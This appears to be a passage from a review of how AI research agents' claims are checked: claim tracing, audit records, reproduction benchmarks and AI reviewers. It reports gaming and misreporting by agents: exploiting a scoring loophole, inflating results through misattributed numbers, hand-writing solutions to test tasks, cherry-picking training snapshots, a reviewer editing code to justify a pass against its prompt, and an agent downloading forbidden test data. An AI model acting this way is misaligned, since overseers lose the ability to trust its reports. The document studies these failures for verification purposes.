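Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions that GPT-6 Astra had graded for the benchmark, using the same instructions and rubric. Claude passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two graders disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which only Claude passed.

When either judge graded a submission more than once, its answers matched on at least 93% of individual items, so random variation explains little of the gap between the two judges. Both also ranked the three groups of agents in the same order, with OpenAI's first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last. The count of 114 failures therefore depends heavily on which judge is grading, but the broad ranking may not.

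Claude was more lenient than the original grader towards every group, and most of all towards Anthropic's own agents. This is consistent with favoritism, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant in a sample this small. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files. No human expert settled their disagreements, so Claude could be the more accurate judge.

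### Attaching the evidence while writing

A number's source is hard to find afterward partly because the agent never recorded it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert values directly from result files instead of retyping them. ScientistOne, a research agent from Google, takes a similar approach. Its paper, *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), describes a *chain of evidence* in which every claim must lead back to a recorded source. A citation must lead to a real publication that supports the statement, a number to a recorded output, and a description of a method to the code that carries it out. A conclusion must follow from these kinds of claims.

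Before writing any prose, ScientistOne drafts an outline in which every factual statement is tagged with its source, such as a line number in the experiment log. A program confirms that the tagged sources exist and that the main score matches the best experiment. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerations, and another pass rewrites or drops whatever failed. After the agent has turned the outline into a paper, a second program, the Claim Verifier, checks the claims again, because a paraphrase may no longer match its source. *Science One Framework*, Google's announcement of the system, reports that the scores go into a read-only record (Meng and Pfister, 2026).

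The Claim Verifier accepts a number if it is within 5% of a value in the tagged log line or up to three lines on either side. Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers passed. People checked the other 12 and found only two to four real mismatches; the rest were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU". But the test is lenient enough to accept 0.8312 in place of 0.8047, and if the log lists several methods on consecutive lines, it might accept a neighboring method's result.

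Meng and colleagues also audited finished papers from ScientistOne and four other research agents. Each agent wrote 15 papers on five problems in computer systems, such as routing data cheaply between cloud regions, and all used the same underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The auditors reran the submitted code and compared its score with the one the paper reported, looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and had language models compare the described method with the code. They left one problem out of the score check because its scores depend on hardware speed.

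| Agent | Score reproduced | Nonexistent references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

Four of AI Scientist-v2's seven score failures were misattributions. In one, the submitted code scored 22.79 but the paper reported 25.39, which came from an *ablation*, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. The model writing the paper had received summaries from every stage and took the number from the wrong one. In three of the four cases, the misattribution made the result look better.

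Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed in the rerun because the submission lacked helper files they needed. This makes the work harder to reproduce, but the agent did not misreport anything.

The reference results reflect how each agent builds its bibliography. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 retrieve references from databases and cited no nonexistent publications, while DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory. The audit checked only that each publication exists, so it would not detect a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

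The score check can also pass a paper that misdescribes its own method. One of AutoResearchClaw's papers came within 3% of the rerun score, just outside the permitted margin, while describing a fast approximate cost model that its code did not contain. In ScientistOne's one mismatch, the paper claimed an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model, and the Claim Verifier had missed this. The same paper called its method a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver", which is nearly the phrase Meng and Pfister use in the announcement as an example of what the other agents made up.

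Meng and colleagues designed both ScientistOne and the audit, and they had to adapt the other four agents to these problems. They advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2's method-code result with the others because that agent fit the problems so poorly. People confirmed the failures in the score and reference checks, but nobody measured how many failures the audit missed. Every problem came with a program that computes a score, which most scientific questions do not have.

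*EviGraph* (2026), a later system, keeps claims and evidence in a graph that the agent inspects and repairs during the research. The paper reports the best overall result on a machine learning benchmark, at 86.45%. This score mainly measures how well the agent did the tasks, so it does not show how many of its claims had adequate evidence.

### Planting errors for an auditor to find

Records are also useful if a person or another AI model can search them for errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that saves a checkpoint after every request its central agent sends to a helper agent. Each checkpoint holds the conversations, the intermediate results and the report so far. A version control system stores the code and labels each change with the step that made it. Separate audit agents can read all of this, and in their read-only mode they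 have no tools for writing or editing files.

Queen and colleagues tested whether this structure helps an auditor by comparing DiscoveryAgent with Kosmos, which leaves a collection of notebooks and transcripts, and a general coding agent, which leaves one large working folder. All three agents had built classifiers for variable stars (stars whose brightness changes). The researchers took 50 claims from each agent, altered 25 of them to inflate the results, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones.

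GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score of 0.965 when auditing DiscoveryAgent. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Scores for Kosmos and the coding agent were lower, and they fell further when smaller models did the auditing. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the report but not the records, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the report alone was of little use to the auditor.

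The layout of the records affected whether audits caught altered claims. One altered claim raised a data coverage figure in Kosmos's report from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the true value was in a separate file that the relevant summary pointed to. For the coding agent, all three audits missed the removal of a warning that the same validation data was used both to choose and to evaluate the model. The evidence was in the folder but spread across several experiments.

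These results probably overstate how well the auditor would do on ordinary papers, where far fewer than half the claims should be false. The three agents had made different claims, so the auditor's test differed for each agent, although Queen and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for the type and difficulty of the alterations. Because the altered claims contradicted the records, the test could not measure whether an auditor notices a mistake that is also in the records.

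Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper, and eight people had an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and code found 0.25 errors each on average. The four who also had the checkpoints and an audit agent found 3.5 each on average. The gap is large for such a small group, but because the second group had both the checkpoints and the agent, it is unclear how much each one helped.

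Detailed records also make it easier to undo a mistake. In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, an audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the test data, which DiscoveryAgent had been told to avoid. It also identified the round of work that included the download. Queen and colleagues went back to the checkpoint before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued, keeping the earlier work.

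### Accurate records of bad experiments

Claim tracing can show that a number came from the experiment a paper describes, but the experiment may still be unsound, as in the blood pressure analysis that counted missing readings as zeros.

A real example comes from the ScientistOne audit, where agents had to arrange a database table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier work. Three agents, including ScientistOne, independently found a loophole: their code moved values into the wrong columns, and the scoring program did not detect this because it checked only the number of rows and characters. When the auditors reran DeepScientist's and ScientistOne's code, both inflated scores reproduced. In a separate check, five AI judges voted on whether the code broke the task's rules. Only two objected to DeepScientist's code and one to ScientistOne's, so both papers passed.

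Queen and colleagues found another case in their own system. While studying genes linked to autoimmune disease, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify *paralogs*, genes that arose from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it treated every gene starting with "CD" as one family. The groups made no biological sense, which undermined that round's conclusion. Tracing the numbers back to the code would not have revealed the error, because the code had produced them. An auditor had to check how the code defined a paralog and know enough biology to recognize that the definition was wrong.

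## Repeating the work: reruns, rebuilt studies, proof checkers and laboratory tests

Repeating a study can reveal more when more of the original work is redone. Rerunning DiscoveryAgent's code would have produced the same meaningless gene families, but a second analyst working only from a written description of the study would probably have looked up real paralogs and got a different answer.

| What someone repeats | What they need | What agreement shows | What can still be wrong |
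|---|---|---|---|
| The code, on the same data | Code, data, settings, seeds, software versions, hardware details | This code and data produce the reported number | Bugs, bad data, selective analysis, poor design |
| The agent, from the same prompt | All of the above, plus prompts, model version and settings, and whatever its tools returned | The result does not depend on one run's choices | Mistakes the model makes every time, bad data, poor design |
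| The study, from its description | A complete account of the methods, and the data | The result does not depend on the original code | Bad data, poor design, a rebuild steered towards the known answer |
| The claim, on new data or in a laboratory | The protocol, raw measurements and instrument settings | The result is not a quirk of the original data | Flaws that both studies share, faulty measurement |

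In the blood pressure study, the first three kinds of repetition could miss the zeros that stood for missing readings if nobody looked at the raw data, and all four could miss the lack of a comparison group.

### Running the same code

A script alone is not enough for a rerun. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends recording library versions, hardware and random seeds, and publishing a statement of what others can and cannot reproduce.

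Reruns usually work when the files are complete. *Scaling Reproducibility* (2026) describes an AI-assisted workflow that repeated up to three estimates from each of 92 studies. The studies all used instrumental variables, a method for estimating cause and effect without a randomized experiment. The workflow succeeded from start to finish for 87% of them, and the failures came from incomplete materials rather than unstable calculations.

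A much larger exercise comes from economics, where several journals have long required authors to publish a replication package with their code and data. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) used a language model to try to repeat the original calculations in 4,452 packages from five leading journals and compare the results with the published findings. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices (78%).

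A discrepancy here is a mismatch between the recalculated and the published findings. The total counts articles, so it doesn't show how many values failed to match, by how much, or whether any conclusion changed. For now, the flags are best treated as places to look rather than confirmed errors, because the workflow may have misunderstood the code. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check that it hasn't. Brodeur's *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* reports that human teams found over 85% of claims reproducible in a set of 110 articles from those fields, so it would be surprising if three-quarters of economics articles had serious mistakes. The numbers are provisional, especially for appendix values, and the researchers revise the workflow as they learn from individual cases.

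Once the code runs, the workflow can also test how fragile a result is. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing a single unit of data changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. A change that large doesn't necessarily undermine an article, because an estimate close to zero can easily double or change sign without affecting the article's conclusions.

### Running the agent again

Restarting an agent shows whether it reaches the same result again, which a fixed random seed does not guarantee. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, then drawing one at random. The seed fixes the draws, but if the probabilities shift even slightly, the same draw can select a different word, and everything the agent does afterward may differ.

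Users cannot keep those probabilities fixed when the model is *hosted*, meaning it runs on a provider's servers. The servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Providers also change the model itself. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes software for recording agent runs, warns that weights (the numbers that define a model) and routing change without notice, so running an agent again is a new experiment. TRACE, a tool from *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), records both the model name the researcher requested and the name the provider reported. This helps, but it would miss a change the provider made under the same name. The output of the agent's tools can vary too, since a web search repeated next month may return different pages.

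Archiving a model with downloadable weights makes a run easier to repeat. For hosted models, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* recommends recording the access dates and the service's address, and repeating the run several times if researchers can't set the random seed.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose a different unit of reproducibility, the run itself. If a run can't be reliably repeated, its record must be detailed enough for others to examine. They would include the plan, tool calls, data and model versions, human approvals, evaluation results, model settings, retrieved sources and hardware. TRACE records similar detail, saving the complete context before each model call and every change to the agent's files. Someone with such a record can follow the agent's decisions and rerun its scripts without calling the model. The record must also be tamper-evident,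 which is why *NovaFabric* calls for cryptographic protection. Ding and colleagues note that experiment-tracking software is already mature, but agents rarely check their reports against its records unless forced to.

Even a perfect record of one run does not show how often the agent would reach the same conclusion. Huang (2026), in *Towards grounded autonomous research*, measured this on a small scale. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 worked through the same 12 computational physics papers separately on two machines, with nothing shared between them. Its task was to reproduce each paper's results, but it often also criticized the methods. For seven of the 12 papers, the agent's criticisms in the two runs fell into overlapping categories, and for two of those the overlap concerned only numerical convergence.

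Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent had a 26% chance of reaching a different conclusion on each run, it would still reach the same one in ten runs out of ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten matching runs therefore cannot rule out that the agent would reach a different conclusion in a quarter of runs. More runs would narrow the range, but they would all repeat any mistake that the model makes consistently.

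### Rebuilding a study from its description

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce 48 social science papers that people had already confirmed were reproducible. The agents had the original data and a description of the methods, but no access to the papers, their code or their results. A program compared the agents' tables with the published ones cell by cell. According to a summary of *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, the best agent got the sign of the estimate right 91% of the time, and its estimate fell inside the original 95% confidence interval more than 80% of the time. Always guessing a positive effect would have got the sign right 68% of the time.

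Missing detail in the original papers was the largest single source of failure. A rebuild may therefore fail even when the original result is right and the agent is competent, because the agent made a reasonable choice where the paper did not specify one.

Hiding the results matters because an agent that can see them can adjust its work until it reproduces them. Huang's agent saw the published values in its main test, which covered 111 computational physics papers. It matched 75.8% of 571 numerical claims to within 5%, with a median deviation of 0.9%. The test included only claims that the agent judged feasible within a few hours, so the rate for all the claims in the papers would be lower.

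In about 42% of the papers, the agent raised a substantive concern about the methods without being asked. It raised 86 of these 88 concerns only after running a calculation. For one tungsten compound, it calculated an energy splitting of 429 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), compared with 571 in the paper. Experiments give 400–410, and the same method reproduced the paper's figure for a related compound to within 2%. Huang concludes that scientific criticism depends on execution. But the agent was told to reproduce the papers, not review them, so the count shows when it happened to notice problems rather than what a careful reading could have found.

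Huang also examined in depth a paper predicting that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony would meet industry targets at gate lengths as short as 5 nanometres. The calculations could be reproduced after a person helped repair outdated simulation software. But the paper assumed that the electrical contacts had no resistance, and reproducing its numbers would not have tested that assumption. The agent calculated that the 5-nanometre device could tolerate a contact resistance of only 31 Ω·µm, while the best existing contacts to such materials have roughly 50–800 Ω·µm. It judged that the paper's conclusion held at 7 nanometres but not at 5.

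### How well agents do the repeating

A failed reproduction is hard to interpret unless someone knows that success was possible. For *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), experts first built and ran their own solution to each of the 93 tasks. The tasks come from papers in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonics, chemistry and robotics, and many require specialist simulation software. An agent receives the paper and a description of what to reproduce, and has 4 to 72 hours to submit a working package.

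The testers then delete every output the agent produced, restore its package in a fresh environment without internet access, and run it from the beginning. Only files regenerated in this *clean replay* count as evidence, so the test catches some of the fabrication that a reader of the paper would miss. The score is a weighted average over criteria, typically about 38 per task, and a reproduction counts as full if it scores above 90%.

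| Agent | Partial score | Full reproductions (of 93) | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.08% | 13 (13.98%) | 72.72% | 69.35% | 52.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.17% | 12 (12.90%) | 71.00% | 69.92% | 51.06% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.07% | 9 (9.68%) | 69.85% | 71.23% | 45.29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.52% | 7 (7.53%) | 66.99% | 67.16% | 47.76% |
| Average of all ten | 49.26% | 8 (8.60%) | 62.73% | 61.83% | 42.91% |

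Modeling covers whether the agent set up the right physical system, and execution covers whether the simulation ran properly. Validation covers whether the processed results support the paper's claim, and it was the weakest stage for every agent. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, only 53 were full reproductions. On one task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra received full marks for execution but only 41.9% for validation. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction.

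The average covers fields with very different scores, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the ten agents tested and also graded the criteria that required scientific judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 refused about 12% of tasks, and Claude Opus 5 did those instead, so the row for Fable 5.1 partly measures Opus 5. These issues are unlikely to fully explain a gap as wide as the one between 59% and 14%.

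*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) addressed a related question in machine learning, where the difficulty of reproducing a result often depends on what the original researchers released. It used one result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. For example, an agent might have to reproduce an image classification accuracy of 79.42%. The agents knew the target but had to work out which settings produced it.

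When the original researchers had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent reproduced 14 of 34 papers (41%). The best rate was 27% without the trained model and 15% without the code. Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most stopped long before the budget ran out. The most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers.

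None of the four models was among the strongest available, and each tried each paper only once. Salunkhe and colleagues checked that the released files were accessible, but accessible files may still not produce the published number, so some failures may be due to the papers rather than the models. The grading is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every attempt from its logs and outputs, and one of three people separately graded each attempt. Claude's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with the human ones at an F1 of 0.82. If Claude and the human graders each passed about 73 attempts, only about 60 attempts would have been passed by both.

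Training can improve this kind of work. For *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built 310 tasks, in each of which an agent must recreate a results figure that was removed from a paper. The agent has an hour and a seventh of a graphics processor, so it often has to design a smaller experiment that still tests the same claim. The researchers trained a fairly small model, Faraday, on 242 of these tasks. Faraday decides what to do and hands most of the programming to Codex, which runs the much larger GPT-5.5.

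Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex working alone on 73% of the tasks it had trained on and 60% of 68 new tasks. Its average advantage on the new tasks was 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex.

One figure the agents had to reproduce showed how well a game-playing agent used skills it had learned by exploring. Faraday had its agent explore and learn the skills, whereas Claude wrote a library of skills by hand, including some that solved the test tasks. Another figure showed a neural network that had learned to produce a regular rhythm. Training failed at first, and Faraday's coding assistant tried to set the network's weights by hand. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. Codex, working alone, pushed the network towards the desired rhythm and then selected a favorable snapshot from training. All of the resulting figures might look right, but Claude's and Codex's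 would provide almost no evidence about the original claims. People who use agents to repeat research therefore need to check the repeated work for fabrication too.

The scores are shaky because GPT-5.5 was the judge as well as one of the competitors and Faraday's assistant. Falck and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's rankings with those of human experts using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, and 0.30 among the experts. If there are no ties, 0.19 means that the judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The comparison used the tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed most, so agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks. Experts preferred Faraday over both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already given it a large lead in those cases.

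### New data and proofs

The repetitions so far mostly reuse the original data or recreate the same simulation. A new sample can expose findings that were peculiar to the old one. Schwartz and colleagues describe a project by Muravyev (2026) that used a language model to reconstruct the main results of 1,328 finance articles and then re-estimate 1,005 of them on data from later years. The outcome can still be ambiguous, since a result that disappears may have been a fluke or true only of the earlier period.

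In mathematics, a computer can check the claim itself. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can confirm each step follows from the rules of logic. The result of the check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came first. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues say machine checking is why the strongest claims of autonomous discovery have come from mathematics and computation.

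People still have to read the statement that the program checked. For example, the Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function (inputs for which it equals zero) have real part ½, apart from the negative even integers. Suppose someone formalized it so that it covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that there are none, so the formal statement would be easy to prove and Lean would accept the proof, but the result would be worthless. A reviewer also has to read the definitions that the statement relies on and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own. These checks are usually much less work than following every step of a long proof.

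Most scientific claims have no such statement to check. A proof could show that the blood pressure analysis calculates an average correctly, but not that a zero in the hospital's database is a missing reading. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether a workflow was built and run correctly, from validation, which checks whether its result matches physical reality. They argue that only measurement can validate a result in the physical sciences.

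### What a laboratory test depends on

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Machine learning systems plan the experiments and interpret the results. According to Chemistry World (2024), its developers reported that it had worked independently for 17 days and made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. *Nature* published the work in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

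The robots made real powders, so nobody had to rely on a simulation, but a person or software still had to identify the powders. A-Lab used X-ray diffraction, which sends X-rays through a sample and records a pattern of peaks that depends on how the sample's atoms are arranged. Software then adjusted a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern fitted the measured one. A good fit shows that the expected crystal is consistent with the pattern, but another crystal may fit as well or better.

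The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop thought the software had done this badly. They also pointed to *compositional disorder*, in which different elements occupy the same positions in a crystal at random. A-Lab's predictions assumed that every element had its own fixed position. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which they wrote with co-workers, concluded that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. Palgrave told Chemistry World that A-Lab had probably discovered nothing.

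Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, responded with more data, which he argued confirmed the syntheses. He accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but meeting it does not show whether a compound is new.

The dispute led to a formal correction on 19 January 2026. In Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, A-Lab's developers explained that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction system, not necessarily to science. They changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the article's title and removed one compound that had been in the system's training data by mistake.

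Szymanski and colleagues reanalyzed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers checked their work. They confirmed the system's conclusion for 36 of the 40 remaining compounds. A-Lab therefore did much better at making its intended compounds than its critics had suggested, though the correction gives no count of how many of the 36 were new to science. The results for the other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, and making them again would not resolve this without a different kind of measurement.

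## How well AI reviewers find errors

A-Lab's developers reanalyzed their diffraction patterns by hand, but few papers will get that much attention. AI reviewers are far cheaper. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that a journal founded and run by AI agents paid $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or under four cents each. Whether such reviews are useful depends on how often the reviewers catch real errors and how often they object to sound work.

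### Testing a reviewer on known errors

An AI reviewer may see only the paper, or also the code, data and logs. It may return a list of criticisms, a score, a verdict on the whole paper or a yes-or-no answer to each item on a checklist, sometimes with a numerical confidence rating. Each type of output needs its own test, because a reviewer can give a paper a sensible score and still miss a bug that produced its main result.

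To measure recall, testers need papers with known errors, which they can get by planting some. For example, a tester could edit the blood pressure paper to claim that the analysis covered 20,000 patients when the code dropped 8,000 of them, then see whether the reviewer notices. A vague complaint about the sample shouldn't count, so the tester has to match each criticism to the specific error. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built *FLAWS*, a benchmark that tests both identifying an error and locating it in the paper.

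Measuring a reviewer's precision takes more work than counting the planted errors it finds. The reviewer usually raises other points too, and some may be real errors that nobody planted, so someone who knows the field has to judge each one. Testers also need sound papers, or corrected versions of the flawed ones, to see how often the reviewer objects when the error is absent.

Errors from published papers make a more realistic test than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its findings were correct. The true share of correct findings may have been somewhat higher, since a published paper can contain real errors that nobody has reported. The other models scored near zero.

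Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often a reviewer flags flawed work than sound work. The example checker in the first section flagged 75% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, so its ratio was 7.5. Multiplying the odds of an error before the check by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. With 20 wrong claims and 80 correct ones, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.875, which is equivalent to the 65% precision in that example. If the ratio is 1, a flag doesn't make an error any more likely.

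### From 30% recall to 99%

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since o3, and the clearest evidence comes from economics. Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and other policies. Its researchers could not afford to have people check them all. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could check them instead.

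CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects) is a codebook that sorts the errors a policy evaluation paper could contain into types. A benchmark based on it measures how many errors of these types a reviewer detects. The researchers who built the benchmark give the example of a hypothetical paper whose author claims to have downloaded US Census data, used a particular regression method and found a positive effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a reviewer should be able to check it.

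On papers with a single error, the first "reasoning" models found around 30% of the errors about eighteen months before the study. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half the errors cost about 90 times less than it had a year earlier.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott give no precision figure for the configuration that scored 99%. They measured precision with an earlier one, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they selected it. The 99% figure also covers only the types of error in the codebook, which they do not claim is complete, so missing other types would not lower a reviewer's score, even if those errors are common in real papers.

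Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error, possibly because a reviewer stops looking once it has found something serious. This drop matters because agents' papers often contain multiple errors. Based on the counts in *Into the Unknown*, at least 40 of its 135 submissions both misdescribed their code and reported numbers that contradicted the evidence. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested 80 reviewer configurations on single errors but only 18 on pairs, and those 18 did not include every new model.

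Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the confidence scores too poorly calibrated to show when human review is unnecessary. A reviewer is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90% of the findings it reports with 90% confidence are correct. An editor could accept a calibrated reviewer's most confident findings and send the doubtful ones to a person.

### Reading the paper, reading the code and running it

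A reviewer cannot find an error that leaves no trace in the material it receives. Luo and colleagues found that a reviewer given only the paper did about as well as chance, and they also broke down its results by type of flaw. They assembled 200 cases for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small model. Its prompt named the flaw to look for and gave rules for detecting it, which made the task easier than an open-ended review.

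*Metric misuse* here means reporting the measure that makes the results look best instead of the one that fits the question. *Post-hoc selection*, described earlier, means using test scores to choose which experiments to report. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the published rates.

| Flaw | Paper alone: recall | Paper alone: false positives | Ratio | With logs and code: recall | With logs and code: false positives | Ratio |
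|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 67% | 52% | 1.3 | 87% | 42% | 2.1 |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 0.8 | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 1.0 | 76% | 29% | 2.6 |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 1.3 | 67% | 27% | 2.5 |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 1.1 | 78.3% | 30.0% | 2.6 |

Detection of leakage improved the most, partly because of how the researchers created the cases. The agents had not leaked test data themselves, so Luo and colleagues edited the code to put the test set into the training data and changed the logs to match. The papers may therefore have contained no sign of the leak, in which case anyone reading only the papers would have had to guess. Natural leaks may also be harder to spot in the code than these were.

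Even with everything available, the reviewer missed a third of the post-hoc selection cases, which it could catch only by comparing every experiment in the logs with the few in the paper. It also wrongly flagged 30% of the cases without a flaw. If 20% of papers had one of these flaws, about 21% of the papers it flagged from the paper alone would be flawed. With the logs and code, that share would rise to about 39%, so most flags would still be wrong.

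Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for the improvement on all four flaws. For one of them, the choice of benchmark, the published accuracies imply a p-value nearer 0.002, which is still strong evidence that the extra files helped.

Running code can reveal problems that are easy to miss when reading it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) describe MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that reads the code and runs it. They tried it on research in mechanistic interpretability, which studies which parts of a neural network produce a given behavior. Claims in this field are often specific enough to test by rerunning an experiment or repeating it on another model.

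MechEvalAgent receives the research plan, the code and data, a code walkthrough, and the final report. It uses several agents built on Claude Code, each of which fills in part of a yes-or-no checklist. One looks for contradictions between the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions. Another repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the expected answer, and a separate agent compares its results with the original ones. MechEvalAgent also tests whether the findings hold for a new model, new data or a related task. The whole review runs three times, and a checklist item must pass every time to count as a pass.

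Bai and colleagues used MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 by a research agent and 10 by people. Three of the researchers filled in the same checklists, with one person per project. They found 87 failures, and MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them (77%). It also reported 51 failures that the human reviewers had missed.

MechEvalAgent's accuracy depends on how many of the 51 failures that only it reported are real. If all of them are, the projects had at least 138 failures, of which MechEvalAgent found 86% and the human reviewers 63%. If none of them are, only 57% of its findings were correct. The human reviewers rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of its findings were sound, but they had helped develop it and rated only one of its three runs. MechEvalAgent also fails an item after a single bad run, which tends to raise recall and lower precision.

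Rerunning code can reveal problems that a human reviewer misses. In a project on how a language model predicts acronyms, the research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got about 0.72 in all three runs. The results differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. The human reviewer found no problem. In another project, a person criticized the agent for switching to a different model without justification, but the code switched only if the first model failed to load.

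The human reviewers also caught errors that MechEvalAgent missed. One noticed that a value of +0.13, which the research agent had presented as applying to a whole multilingual task, came only from the translation part. Finding this misattribution required understanding what the number was supposed to measure.

Bai and colleagues also tested one version of the reviewer that saw only the report and another that could read the code but not run it. Agreement with the human reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45% on average. Some of the drop was inevitable, because the checklist asks whether the code runs, which a reviewer cannot establish by reading it. With less evidence, both versions also marked too many items as failed.

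A reviewer that can run code may also change it. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a passing verdict, although its prompt forbade this. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this, and Bai and colleagues added file restrictions and version control. Even so, the reviewer occasionally altered its own copy of the code before running it, so it was no longer testing the original. The safest arrangement is to give the reviewer a disposable copy and compare that copy with the original after the review.

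### A journal run by agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the preprint platform alphaXiv, describes the largest trial of agents checking each other's research. According to Maier, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks, and the agents produced 936 studies with code and data. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running the code.

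These agents did well on the earlier safeguards. They kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. They also audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved outputs, and every claim they tested reproduced. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, sometimes within hours. The agents reported support for their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all the studies, so they were evidently willing to publish negative results.

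In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, whose reviews cost less than four cents each. Its text-only referees identified the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

These referees objected to 69% of flawed drafts and 63% of unflawed ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1. If 20% of submissions were flawed, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw to about 22%, and no objection would lower it to about 17%. With only sixteen drafts, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.8, and even 1.8 would raise the chance only to 31%.

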